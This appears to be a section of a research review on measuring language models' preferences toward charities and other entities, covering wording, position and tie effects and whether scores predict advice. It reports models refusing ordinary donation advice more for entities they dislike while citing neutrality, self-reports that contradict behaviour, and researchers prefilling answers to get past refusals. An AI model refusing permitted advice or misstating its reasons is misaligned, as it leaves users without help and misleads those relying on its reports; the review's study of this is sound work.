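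Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, ran a larger, preregistered test on Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option on a list. Jev classified texts, such as messages from bank customers. The researchers added one option at a time and measured the change in the log-odds between the right label and the strongest wrong one. They then repeated the test with two other models. The right-hand column shows how far each shift would move a probability of 50%.

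| How the model sees the options | Typical shift in log-odds | Equivalent change from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B scores each option separately | 0.01 to 0.03 | To about 50% or 51% |
| Jev receives the list of options | 0.20 to 0.52 | To between 55% and 63% |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base has all the options in its prompt | 0.70 to 1.10 | To between 67% and 75% |

The shifts for Jev were smallest with irrelevant options that received at most 0.1% of the probability and largest with paraphrases of the wrong label. Under Luce's axiom, an exact copy of an option should take probability from every other option in proportion to that option's share, which would have cut the right label's average from 66% to about 49%. The average fell only to 64%, because the paraphrase took most of its share from the wrong label it resembled. Similarly, if a list contains both Oxfam and Oxfam America, the two could split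 the support that a single entry would have received.

The Qwen prompt is the closest of the three to a direct ranking, but the researchers gave it to a small model without chat training, so the shifts may be smaller in leading models. The task also had right answers, so they could measure how separate scoring affected accuracy. When they asked Jev a yes-or-no question about each option, adding options no longer changed the scores, but the highest-scoring option was the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often than with the list. Seeing the options together evidently helped the model tell them apart, so context from a list isn't always a distortion.

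An entity that wins all its pairwise comparisons may not top a list. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) tested another model that selects from a list of options. In 22% to 38% of the model's errors on the full list, the right option had beaten every other option in pairwise questions.

### What a fresh session leaves in place

Every fresh session starts with the same wording of the question and the same system prompt (standing instructions for the whole conversation), if there is one. The model also has the same general tendencies in every session, such as a lean towards famous names. Averaging over repeated sessions can't remove the effects of any of these.

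In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested how the task in which a question appears affects the model's answer. Five models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as having "better vibes" or being more democratic. In some prompts the model made the choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and in others it had no task. They repeated each question 20 times in each context and presented the countries in both orders.

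For each model and trait, the researchers compared the choices in every pair of contexts and found significant differences in 37% of comparisons, far more than the 5% or so expected by chance. Llama-3.1-8B was the least sensitive to context, with 15 significant differences out of 60, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive, with 33. All five models leaned more towards countries of the Global South when writing a video script and more towards the Global North when they had no task. The models could reason before answering, but the patterns were similar when the researchers repeated the experiment with single-token answers. This suggests that the differences didn't depend on the models working out what each audience would like.

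They also measured utilities for 50 outcomes with a Thurstone model. The broad order was similar in every context, but the exchange rates between outcomes changed by a factor of 2.47 at the median. The exchange rates that Mazeika and colleagues report for human lives in different countries may therefore hold only when the question is asked without a task.

The tasks gave the models no information about the countries except their names, so each resulting ranking is a prior. A model can evidently have several priors towards the same country, depending on the task. The ranking from a bare question was near the northern end of the range for every model, so it isn't an average of these priors.

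### Fifty ways to ask the same question

In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied choices with no obvious right answer. They used three sets of items: 200 numbers below 1,000, 200 common American first names and 199 names of fictional cities. They had a language model write 50 versions of the question "Which of these two names do you prefer?", such as "Which of these two names would you champion?". They formed 200 pairs from each set and asked about every pair in both orders and all 50 wordings, making 20,000 comparisons per set and model.

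The models had strong preferences for surface features. The table shows how often an item with each feature beat an item with less of it or none.

| Feature | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 Mini | Qwen 3.5 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher number | 70% | 78% | 79% | 76% | 72% |
| Prime number | 64% | 60% | 62% | 73% | 72% |
| Name starts with a vowel | 76% | 74% | 60% | 74% | 75% |
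| Name more popular for babies in 2020 | 72% | 75% | 65% | 67% | 75% |
| Name more popular for babies in 1960 | 40% | 34% | 42% | 34% | 37% |
| Listed first (numbers) | 59% | 50% | 63% | 48% | 57% |
| Listed first (names) | 52% | 51% | 82% | 51% | 57% |
| Listed first (cities) | 51% | 47% | 51% | 39% | Not tested |

Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first of two names 82% of the time but the first of two cities only 51% of the time, so a position effect measured with one kind of name may not apply to another. The study's title refers to a weaker preference for names with soft-sounding letters ("bouba") over sharp-sounding ones ("kiki").

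These win rates don't isolate the effect of each feature, because features overlap. For instance, multiples of 10 won only 37% to 52% of their comparisons, but being a multiple of 10 raised a number's chance of winning by 31% to 35% in pairs that were otherwise as similar as possible.

If the sound of a name affects choices between charities too, part of what looks like an attitude to a charity is an attitude to its name. A researcher could check this with charities that have two well-known names, such as Doctors Without Borders, also known as Médecins Sans Frontières.

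The wording of the question strengthened or weakened many of these preferences. When the question was "which one would you put first?", the model overwhelmingly chose the item that came first in the alphabet or on the number line, apparently because it took the question to be about sorting. Other effects had no obvious explanation. For example, "Please identify your preferred option among these two names" gave unusual results, although it seems to mean the same as the original question. In four of the 14 combinations of model and item set, the wording explained more of the variation in the results than the pair of items being compared did.

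Blumer and colleagues also measured how consistent the answers were under each wording, using an earlier dataset that covered every pair. They calculated the share of answers that conflict with the ranking that fits the answers best. For numbers, this share ranged from 0.2% with "which one would you put first?" to about a third with "Which of the two numbers do you personally fancy?". The most consistent wording was the one that had turned the question into a sorting task. A researcher who used only that wording would find almost no circular preferences and no position effect, and might conclude that the model had a very clear preference among numbers.

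Wording probably matters most when the options differ as little as two arbitrary numbers do. Trhlik and colleagues note that the preferences Mazeika and colleagues measured among very different outcomes stayed coherent after rewording and translation into seven languages. For charities of the same type, the effect of wording may be somewhere in between.

The way researchers compile a list can also affect the results. Blumer and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash invent the city names in one long list, and it produced runs of names with a common theme, such as Springdale, Summerwind, Autumnwood and Winterfell. When it later compared the names in pairs, it favoured some themes, including mythology and ancient cities, and disfavoured others, including medieval trades and chess. The Gemini models also tended to prefer names from later in the list, but this may just be because mythology and ancient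 cities came late. If a model suggests the charities for a study, its habits will influence both which charities are listed and which win. Taking the names from an outside source, such as a public register, avoids this.

Repeating a question in fresh sessions can make the bias of a single wording look like a reliable result. In Kang's pilot study of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, forced yes-or-no answers were nearly deterministic for 17 of 18 pairs of questions, so asking again would have given almost the same results. But changing which labels stood for "yes" and "no" altered several findings.

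Suppose a model picks charity A 55% of the time on average across all reasonable wordings, but the rate varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The researcher can run 100 fresh sessions.

| Wordings | Sessions per wording | Typical error in the estimate of 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 15.7 points |
| 10 | 10 | 6.7 points |
| 50 | 2 | 5.2 points |

With one wording, the sampling error is less than 5 points, so a second run would probably give a similar answer and wouldn't reveal the larger error that comes from the wording. Averaging over ten wordings removes most of that larger error at no extra cost. Blumer and colleagues recommend using several different kinds of wording, since paraphrases of one question may share a bias that averaging can't remove.

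## What happens when the model has no preference or refuses?

A model may have no preference between two charities, have no information about either, or need information about the donor's priorities to choose. In a forced choice it has to name one anyway, so the recorded answers can look like strong preferences.

*Labels, Sources and Routes* (Satla and Nagaraj, 2026) tested 59 model versions by having them choose among options such as ZK, MP, RV and QT, after telling them that the labels were meaningless. The choices were significantly uneven in 199 of 363 tests with arbitrary labels. One Cohere model picked RV in 47 of 48 valid answers, even though the order of the list kept changing. If RV had been a charity, a researcher would have recorded a 98% preference for it. Because the researchers requested a temperature of zero, this figure shows how consistently the model chose RV but doesn't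 measure the strength of a preference.

Models can also describe a choice as random when it isn't. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) made ten models choose between demographic groups without giving them any relevant information, and some replies described the choice as random. When the researchers swapped the order of the options, these choices stayed with the same group more than 55% of the time in 45 of the 50 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with the 50% expected from random picks. The researchers identified these replies with a keyword search, which can misclassify replies.

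The rest of the prompt can also easily sway a choice that has no preference behind it. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, had models choose for an invented user whom the prompt described as having no colour preference. When they changed only the user's attitude to risk, the models' choice between a bright phone case and a muted one often changed too. For five open-weight models, the probabilities moved by more than 15 percentage points in 38% to 76% of test cases, compared with at most 4% when the prompt stated a colour preference. The models could usually report correctly that the user had no preference.

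### Modelling ties

If a researcher lets the model answer "equal", the simplest treatments are to drop these answers or to count each as half a win for both entities. But the Bradley-Terry model gives ties a probability of zero, so it can't predict how often they will occur. The statistician R. R. Davidson published an extension in 1970 that can. As Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, explain, the three possible outcomes have probabilities in the proportions

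A wins : B wins : tie = π(A) : π(B) : δ√(π(A)π(B)),

where π is an entity's strength, as before, and δ measures how readily the respondent declares ties. Two equally strong entities tie with probability δ/(2 + δ). The table shows the probabilities when δ is 1.

| Strengths of A and B | A wins | B wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 4 and 1 | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| 16 and 1 | 76% | 5% | 19% |

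When the answer isn't a tie, A beats B with the usual Bradley-Terry odds, which are 4 to 1 in the middle row. If every pair gets the same number of answers, the fitted order is the same as in a league table that gives two points for a win and one for a tie. Ties then affect both the order of the entities and the distances between them.

*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes an alternative, the Rao-Kupper model of 1967, in which a tie means that the difference was too small for the judge to notice. Both models assume that ties are most common between nearly equal entities. This assumption suits the answer "equal" better than "it depends", which a language model might say about any two politicians, even if it strongly favours one. A researcher should therefore record the two answers separately. Checking the fit is also worthwhile, because in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry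 model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) Davidson's model unexpectedly fitted the results worse than the simple treatments did.

Human studies also have to choose whether to offer a "no preference" option. In listening tests, according to *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (2026), offering one goes against an international standard for paired comparisons but tends to make the results more precise. The option also separates indifference from disagreement. A language model that answers "equal" 20 times and one that picks each charity ten times both score 50%, but only the first gave the same answer every time.

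### Do models use a neutral option sensibly?

Some models rarely choose a neutral option even when it is correct. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which none of the listed options met the requirements. GPT-5.2 chose "none of the above" 61% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet chose it 3% of the time. Neither model chose it when a listed option was correct.

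Other models often decline to choose, and the answers they do give can still be lopsided. Marcuzzi and colleagues added "Prefer not to answer" to their comparisons. When they asked whether a man or a woman was more likely to have made a toxic statement, Qwen3.5-27B chose this option 84% of the time. In its other answers, the gap between the two groups was 63 percentage points, up from 45 under forced choice. Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that a high rate of neutral answers can mask a bias. However, the model may have answered only when it leaned most strongly toward one group, so the 63-point gap doesn't show how it would have answered the questions it declined.

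A neutral option doesn't always change the order, though. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models two conflicting facts, each attributed to a different kind of source, such as a government agency or a social media user. Under forced choice, every model had a consistent order of trust among four kinds of source, without cycles. With "Can't be answered" as a third option, all 13 orders still had no cycles, and 11 were unchanged. Most models gave the new option less than half the probability, although nothing in the prompt showed which fact was true.

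The position of the neutral option also matters. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) found that moving the "unknown" option changed the overall abstention rate only from about 93% to 95%, but 7.8% of questions switched between an answer and an abstention. Researchers who shuffle the entities should therefore shuffle the neutral option with them.

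### What happens when researchers drop neutral answers

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues tested 24 models to see how neutral options affect the match between a model's stated ranking of 16 values and the ranking implied by its choices in 3,000 dilemmas. The values, such as privacy and truthfulness, come from principles that AI companies have published.

In the forced version, the models had to pick a value or an action. In the expanded version, they could also answer that the two were equal or that it depended. The stated questions used five wordings and both orders. Another model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the replies into the four types. The researchers then dropped the neutral replies, ranked the values by win rate for the stated questions and by Elo for the dilemmas, and calculated Spearman's rho between the two rankings.

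Neutral replies made up between 48.2% and 100% of stated answers, depending on the model. In the dilemmas, the Llama models mostly still chose an action, while versions of Mistral-3-8B were neutral nearly every time. The correlations changed with the format:

| Stated questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely, about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
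| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Higher overall, about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The researchers attribute the increase to neutral options removing weak preferences. If a model barely favours privacy over creativity, a forced answer adds noise to the ranking, while a neutral answer is excluded. The longer list of options may also have changed the models' decisive answers. To separate these explanations, a researcher could limit the forced answers to pairs on which the model was decisive in the expanded version and check whether the correlation rises by as much.

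The drop in the last row has a simpler cause, which is a lack of data. If a model is neutral in 98% of the 3,000 dilemmas, only 60 are left to rank 16 values, so the ranking is mostly noise. Even two unrelated rankings of 16 items correlate beyond ±0.5 about one time in 20. A correlation near zero therefore doesn't show that the model acts against its stated values. Mahajan and colleagues call the correlation unreliable in this case and recommend modelling neutral answers instead of discarding them.

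Dropping neutral answers can also put values in a misleading order. Each value appeared in 150 stated questions, which could have come out like this in an invented example:

| | Wins | Losses | Neutral | Win rate without neutral answers | Win rate with neutral answers as half-wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 2 | 0 | 148 | 100% | 51% |
| Truthfulness | 60 | 10 | 80 | 86% | 67% |

If the researcher drops the neutral answers, privacy ranks first based on two replies, but counting neutral answers as half-wins puts truthfulness ahead. Mahajan and colleagues rejected keeping neutral answers because it would create many ties in the rankings, but ties may accurately describe a model that is neutral about most pairs.

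The question format also affected whether more capable models had a closer match between stated and revealed preferences. Among the 16 models with a published capability score, they did only when the stated-preference questions allowed neutrality and the dilemmas didn't. When both forced a choice, the relationship between capability and match was slightly negative and not significant.

These results are about abstract values, and "it depends" is a more natural answer to "privacy or truthfulness?" than to a question about two named charities. Both parts of the study also present two options at a time, so the results don't show how neutral answers would affect a direct ranking or a set of ratings.

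### Starting the answer for the model

A refusal, unlike a neutral answer, may reveal nothing about how the entities compare. In an early version of their experiments, Slama and colleagues got so many refusals that they couldn't interpret their accuracy data. They then wrote the start of the model's answer themselves. A chat model continues the text so far, so if its reply starts with "The charity with the most positive impact is", the most likely next words are the name of a charity rather than a refusal.

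For one company's models, the researchers inserted the opening into the reply itself, which Anthropic's developer documentation calls *prefill*. They instructed the other company's models to begin with a similar statement. If a reply still didn't name exactly one of the two entities, they resent the question, up to 100 times.

Slama and colleagues got nearly complete data by starting the model's answer for it and retrying when the reply was invalid. The lowest share of valid trials was 93.3%, for Model D's donation advice. Retrying alone would not have been enough. When they asked for donation advice without starting the answer, Model D gave no valid reply to 37% of the questions after 100 attempts.

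Starting a model's answer for it makes the test less realistic, as the researchers acknowledge, because most users don't do this. Retrying also hides how reluctant the model was. If a model refuses 95% of the time, 100 attempts will produce at least one valid answer with a probability of 99.4%, and the data will look the same as if it had answered at once. A model that names charity A in 4% of attempts, names B in 1% and otherwise refuses will be recorded as choosing A 80% of the time, although 19 out of 20 users would get no recommendation.

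Researchers can't repeat the whole procedure on some newer models. Claude 4.6 and later models don't accept an answer that the researcher has started for them, according to Agno's software changelog *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). Researchers can still instruct the model to begin with a particular phrase, but the model can ignore the instruction.

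### How missing answers distort a ranking

When their answers were not started for them, the models in this study refused more often if they ranked one of the entities low, and especially if they ranked both low. Leaving out these refusals can change the ranking. In an invented example, a model always prefers company A to B, B to C and C to D, and the researcher asks ten questions about each pair. The model answers all ten about A and B. It refuses two of the ten when C is compared with A or with B, seven when D is compared with A or with B, and nine when C is compared with D.

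| | Wins–losses, no refusals | Batch Elo | Wins–losses, refusals dropped | Batch Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30–0 | 1980 | 21–0 | 1836 |
| B | 20–10 | 1660 | 11–10 | 1516 |
| C | 10–20 | 1340 | 1–16 | 1260 |
| D | 0–30 | 1020 | 0–7 | 1388 |

D rises above C although it never wins. The model refused most of the comparisons that D would have lost, so D's batch Elo stayed close to the starting value of 1500. The share of valid comparisons won still ranks them correctly (6% for C and 0% for D), as would a Bradley-Terry fit with a small penalty term, because neither method treats a missing comparison as a draw.

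Neither method helps if refusals depend on the answer the model would have given. Suppose a model would choose C over D 60% of the time, but refuses in 10% of the cases where it would have chosen C and 60% of those where it would have chosen D. Out of 100 comparisons, it then chooses C 54 times and D 16 times, so C gets 77% of the valid answers. More retries won't correct this, because the same refusal rates apply to each retry. A researcher can at least report the range of possible results. If a model chooses C three times in ten and refuses the other seven, C's share without refusals could be between 30% and 100%.

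Rankings with missing names have a similar problem. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso, 2017) gives an example with three items, whose strengths in a Plackett-Luce model are 14, 5 and 1, and each ranking shows only its top two. The second item beats the third in 83% of full rankings, but in only 56% of the shortened rankings that contain both. Both appear only when the strongest item comes last, which is rare and means that the weakest did unusually well. The results would be distorted in the same way if a language model left its least favourite charity out of each list and the researcher treated the omissions as random.

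### Refusals in each format

When a model refuses one pairwise question, the researcher loses one result, and the two entities' other comparisons can still place them on the scale. When it refuses to rank a list, the researcher loses the results for every name, including those that would not have triggered a refusal. If each name independently had a 2% chance of triggering a refusal, a model would refuse about 4% of pairs but 52% of lists of 36. The researcher could remove the names that seem to cause the refusals, but these may be the ones the model dislikes most.

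If a model refuses to rate an entity, only that entity lacks a score for the round. Asking about entities separately may also make refusals less common. In hiring and similar scenarios, the models that Marcuzzi and colleagues tested took the neutral option in 38% to 98% of comparisons between men and women, but in at most 16% of yes-or-no questions about one group. For toxic statements, however, some models skipped more of the separate questions than of the comparisons.

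When asked for a rating, a model can avoid the question without refusing it. On a scale from 1 to 9, a 5 could mean that a politician is average, that the model has too little information, or that it is avoiding a judgment. A separate "no opinion" option can reduce the number of 5s given for the last two reasons. Pairwise questions are another check. If a model rates ten politicians at 5 but consistently picks the same one over the other nine, in both orders and across several wordings, those ratings probably weren't neutral.

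## Which method better predicts a model's advice and choices?

No published study seems to have tested pairwise scores, rankings and ratings against the same behaviour. Pairwise scores have predicted donation advice very well, but nobody knows whether rankings or ratings would have done as well. If a model's pairwise choices put charity A first and its ratings put charity B first, a researcher can compare the two methods by asking the model which charity it recommends.

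### Donation advice and refusals

After measuring preferences, Slama and colleagues asked the same five models for two kinds of advice. In the first, a user who has won $1,000 names two entities and asks which should get the money. The researchers asked about every pair and scored the answers with batch Elo, as they had for preferences. In the second, a user who has won $100,000 wants to divide it among 36 entities, giving more to the more useful ones and no two the same amount. The researchers took the median of five answers for each entity, as they had for the direct rankings.

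The table shows Spearman correlations between the pairwise preference scores and each kind of advice. In the last row, which covers refusals, a positive figure means that a model refused more often when an entity had a lower score.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on pairs (72 entities) | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Division of $100,000 (36 entities) | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
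| Refusals to advise (72 entities) | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.81 |

A correlation of 0.98 means that an entity's rank in the advice typically differs from its rank in the preferences by about four places out of 72. The researchers asked the preference and advice questions in separate queries, so the models couldn't have matched their advice to an earlier answer. The researchers never told the models to act on their preferences, but they did tell them in the prompt for pairs that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to rely on their own leanings.

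To study refusals, the researchers repeated the pairwise advice questions without starting the answer for the model. They asked each question three times in each order and added up the attempts for each entity. The effect of preference on refusals varied greatly between models. When the first entity's preference score was one standard deviation higher, Model A needed about 0.3 fewer attempts to answer and Model D about 15.5 fewer. Two disliked entities together caused more refusals than their separate effects would predict. Under the fitted formula, Model D needed about 43 more attempts when both entities were one standard deviation below average than it did for an average pair.

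Preferences predicted each entity's total refusals much better than they predicted refusals of single questions. The two entities' scores explained only 5% to 31% of the variation in attempts between questions. Each entity's total covers 426 questions, so most of the other influences average out.

The models' reasons for refusing also varied with their preferences. When Models C, D and E refused questions about the quarter of entities they liked most, they called the donation a personal decision 96% to 99% of the time. For the quarter they liked least, they gave this reason 51% to 61% of the time and cited neutrality in 27% to 30% of refusals. A model's claim that it must stay neutral may therefore reflect its preference.

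### When the measurement resembles the behaviour

Slama and colleagues used pairwise scores as the predictor in all of these tests. They didn't check how well the direct rankings predicted the advice, and they didn't collect ratings. Their results show that pairwise scores predict well, but not whether they predict better than rankings or ratings.

The highest correlations also come from donation choices, the behaviour that most resembles the measurement. Both prompts name two entities, require a choice between them, describe that choice as subjective, and supply the start of the answer. The model has to pick the entity with the most positive impact on the world in the measurement, and the one that should get the donation in the behavioural test. A model that assigns donations according to where they would do the most good will treat these as the same question.

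Errors can also carry over from one task to the other. Both tasks used the same uneven split of orders, three to two. If the more frequent order was also the same in both, a model that always picked the first name would produce identical scores for preferences and advice, and so a perfect correlation. The models clearly didn't do this, because their pairwise scores also matched rankings of shuffled lists, but a weaker bias of the same kind could still raise the correlation slightly.

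The lower correlations for dividing the money fit this explanation, but they could also come from noise. An entity's score for pairwise advice is based on up to 355 answers, while its median share of the $100,000 is based on five. Suppose the true correlation between preference and advice is 0.99 for both tasks, and that two runs of the same task would correlate at 0.99 for the preference questions, 0.99 for the pairwise advice and 0.85 for the division. The observed correlations would then be about 0.98 for pairwise advice and 0.91 for the division. Those are close to the real figures for Models C, D and E, although the example assumes no effect of format.

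The published correlations put some limits on how well rankings could have predicted behaviour. If pairwise scores correlate at *r* with rankings and at *a* with the behaviour, the correlation between rankings and the behaviour must lie between *ra* − √((1 − *r*²)(1 − *a*²)) and *ra* + √((1 − *r*²)(1 − *a*²)). For Models C and D, *r* was 0.91, which gives the following limits.

| Behaviour | Pairwise scores (measured) | Rankings (possible range) |
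|---|---|---|
| Advice on pairs | 0.98 | 0.81 to 0.97 |
| Division of $100,000 | 0.90 | 0.64 to almost 1 |

Pairwise scores therefore probably predict these two models' pairwise advice better than rankings do, assuming that the 0.98 for all 72 entities also holds for the 36 that the models ranked. Either method could be better at predicting how the models divide the money, a task that resembles ranking because the model sees the whole list.

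A small change in the question can also change a model's favourite. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models to name a brand, choose one, recommend one, and say which of their recommendations they would pick, for each of 42 kinds of product and service. For social networks, the most common answers were Facebook, Instagram, Mastodon and Reddit respectively. The most common answer differed from the brand models named most often in 6 of the 42 categories when they were asked to choose, in 16 when asked to recommend, and in 26 when asked to pick from their recommendations.

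Asking a model to choose, recommend or pick a brand often gave different winners, even though all three verbs sound like ways to measure preference. This is more surprising than a difference between the brand a model recommends and the one that first comes to mind. A researcher who measured preference with one of the three verbs could get a misleadingly low correlation with advice that used another. Parikh compared only the top answers, though, and two complete rankings can correlate highly even if their winners differ.

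The brand a model would pick may matter more to users than the brand it names. In a spot check, Claude Opus 5.5 could search the web before answering but didn't in any of the 42 categories. It also moved away from the commonly named brand in 25 of the 26 categories where the other models did.

### Free choices and stated priorities

In an early-2025 study, Mazeika and colleagues tested whether pairwise scores predict a model's answers to open-ended questions, such as which painting it would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. They had already scored each possible answer, and they counted how often the model named the highest-scoring one. The share rose with model size and passed 60% in the largest models tested.

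Naming the single top option is a harder test than the one that gave a correlation of 0.98. Suppose ten paintings have Bradley-Terry scores one unit apart, so the model prefers each painting to the next one down 73% of the time. If the model chose among all ten according to Luce's axiom, it would name the top painting only 63% of the time. A result just above 60% is therefore compatible with a model whose choices closely follow its scores. The test also has a weakness, because a painting might win both the pairwise comparisons and the open question just by being the most famous.

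Other studies compare models' choices with the priorities that models state. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four models descriptions of patients and asked them to diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. In separate queries, the models estimated the probability of illness and stated how bad a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral would each be.

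Suppose a patient has an 8% chance of being ill, and the penalty is 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for deferring. If the penalty for a missed illness is 10, ruling out the illness has an expected penalty of 0.08 × 10 = 0.8 and diagnosing it has one of 0.92, so deferring is best at 0.5. If the penalty for a missed illness is only 2, ruling it out is best, with an expected penalty of 0.16. A model whose stated penalty is 10 but which acts as if it were 2 would therefore rule out the illness, although its stated penalties imply deferring.

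The researchers estimated the costs that best explained each model's decisions, then checked how often each set reproduced that model's decisions.

| Model | Costs stated for the task in general | Costs stated for the particular case | Costs fitted to decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% |
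| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% |

Picking one of the three actions at random would match a third of the decisions, so the costs GPT-5 stated with minimal reasoning did worse than chance. The fitted costs have an advantage because they were estimated from the same decisions they are compared with. Some models also deferred almost every time, which makes their decisions easy to match. Even so, the gap is large for three of the four models.

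When Yamin and colleagues added each model's own probability estimate to the prompt, the models deferred less and their fitted costs changed substantially. A model's choices under one prompt can therefore be poor predictors of its choices under another, even when they are better predictors than the model's description of itself.

*Mind the Gap* found that allowing neutral answers changes how well models' stated values match their choices in dilemmas. The researchers also tried to improve the match by putting each model's stated ranking of 16 values into its system prompt before it faced the dilemmas. The match got worse for many models, and consistently so for the Claude models.

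### When measured preferences don't carry over

Preferences measured from a model's choices don't necessarily predict its other choices. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave three open-weight models 15 sets of choices of the kind economists use to measure generosity and concern for the environment, such as how to divide money between oneself and another person. The models also played three games in which their own earnings could conflict with a partner's earnings or with the environment.

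The researchers described both kinds of behaviour with the same formula, which includes an altruism weight *a* for how much the partner's money counts compared with the model's own. In one game, a player can keep a token or contribute it. Suppose a contributed token returns 0.6 to the player and 0.8 to the partner. If *a* is 0.5, contributing is worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7 and keeping the token is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the player should contribute. If *a* is 0, contributing is worth 0.6 and keeping the token is worth 1, so the player should keep it.

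All three models had an altruism weight of about 0.5 in the 15 sets of choices but close to zero in the games, where they also showed less concern for the environment. The researchers then used the preferences from the sets of choices to predict the last round of each game, where planning ahead no longer matters. In every game, the models earned more for themselves than predicted.

One possible reason is that dividing money with a stranger is obviously a question about generosity, while a game looks like something to win. The models' behaviour in games wasn't random, though, because preferences estimated from one game helped predict choices in the others. The mismatch was smaller when Abels and colleagues prompted the models with 23 profiles that specified what to value. The estimated weights then correlated with the intended ones at 0.83 in the first tasks and 0.87 to 0.92 in the games.

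These results are a reason for caution in studies of entities. A model might favour a charity in every donation question but not when, for example, it has to allocate a limited budget that also pays for its own tools.

### Specific questions and separate sessions

The closest thing to a direct comparison of measures is *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether two kinds of questionnaire predict the same four behaviours in 11 models. One was a standard personality test with general items. The other asked about each behaviour directly, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in an upcoming card game.

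When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the specific questions predicted three of the behaviours to some degree, while the best personality traits had correlations of only 0.06 to 0.07. The researchers then moved the questionnaire to a separate session. The table shows the correlations for the specific questions and how well each behaviour in one session predicted the same behaviour in the other.

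| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate sessions | Behaviour across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting confidence honestly | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Going along with others' answers | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Taking risks in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Stereotyped associations | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

In the second row, the questionnaire appeared to predict whether a model would go along with others, but only because the model could still read the questionnaire when it did the task. Slama and colleagues avoided this problem by using separate queries. The last row shows a stable relationship in the wrong direction, with models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias giving more stereotyped answers.

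These correlations cannot be compared with the 0.98 for donation advice, because Kocielnik and colleagues correlated answers across 54 variations in settings and prompts for each model, whereas Slama and colleagues correlated scores across entities. A model's preferences could differ greatly between charities but hardly change with temperature, and large differences are much easier to predict than small ones.

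Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked 25 models to describe their own tendencies, such as caution and wordiness, then had people rate samples of the models' writing. Across models, the average correlation between self-description and human rating was 0.09. Self-descriptions from rating items and from multiple-choice scenarios about the same tendencies put the models in unrelated orders.

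Contreras also had three language models rate the writing. Models' self-descriptions of how responsive they are to users correlated at 0.53 with the language models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. So a predictor and an outcome can agree partly because both come from language models, even if their formats differ.

### A test that would decide the question

In 1996, Maio and colleagues compared rankings and ratings as predictors in people, and a similar experiment on language models would be straightforward. A researcher would measure each model's priors towards the same entities using pairwise questions, rankings and ratings, with the same set of wordings for each format. The researcher would then ask for several kinds of advice in fresh sessions, so that no one format has the advantage throughout.

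| Advice or choice | Closest measurement format |
|---|---|
| "Should I give $1,000 to A or B?" | Pairwise comparison |
| "How should I divide $100,000 among these charities?" | Direct ranking |
| "I have $1,000. How much of it should I give to A?" | Rating |
| "Which health charity should I give to?", with no charities named | None |
| The model picks A or B, then has to write a fundraising appeal for it | Pairwise comparison |

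The last row adapts a design by Wang and colleagues in which models had to carry out the tasks they chose. It tests a choice that affects the model's own work, but how well the model then does that work is a separate question.

If a shared format explains most of the agreement, each measure should best predict the advice that resembles it: pairwise scores in the first row, rankings in the second and ratings in the third. If one measure also predicts the advice that resembles the other measures, that is much better evidence that it captures the model's prior. The open question in the fourth row is the most neutral, but models may name only a few well-known charities, so their answers would provide little information about the bottom of the list. Asking about many causes and countries would lead models to name more charities. Fixed rules or human readers should identify the charity in each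 reply, given what Contreras found about language models as raters.

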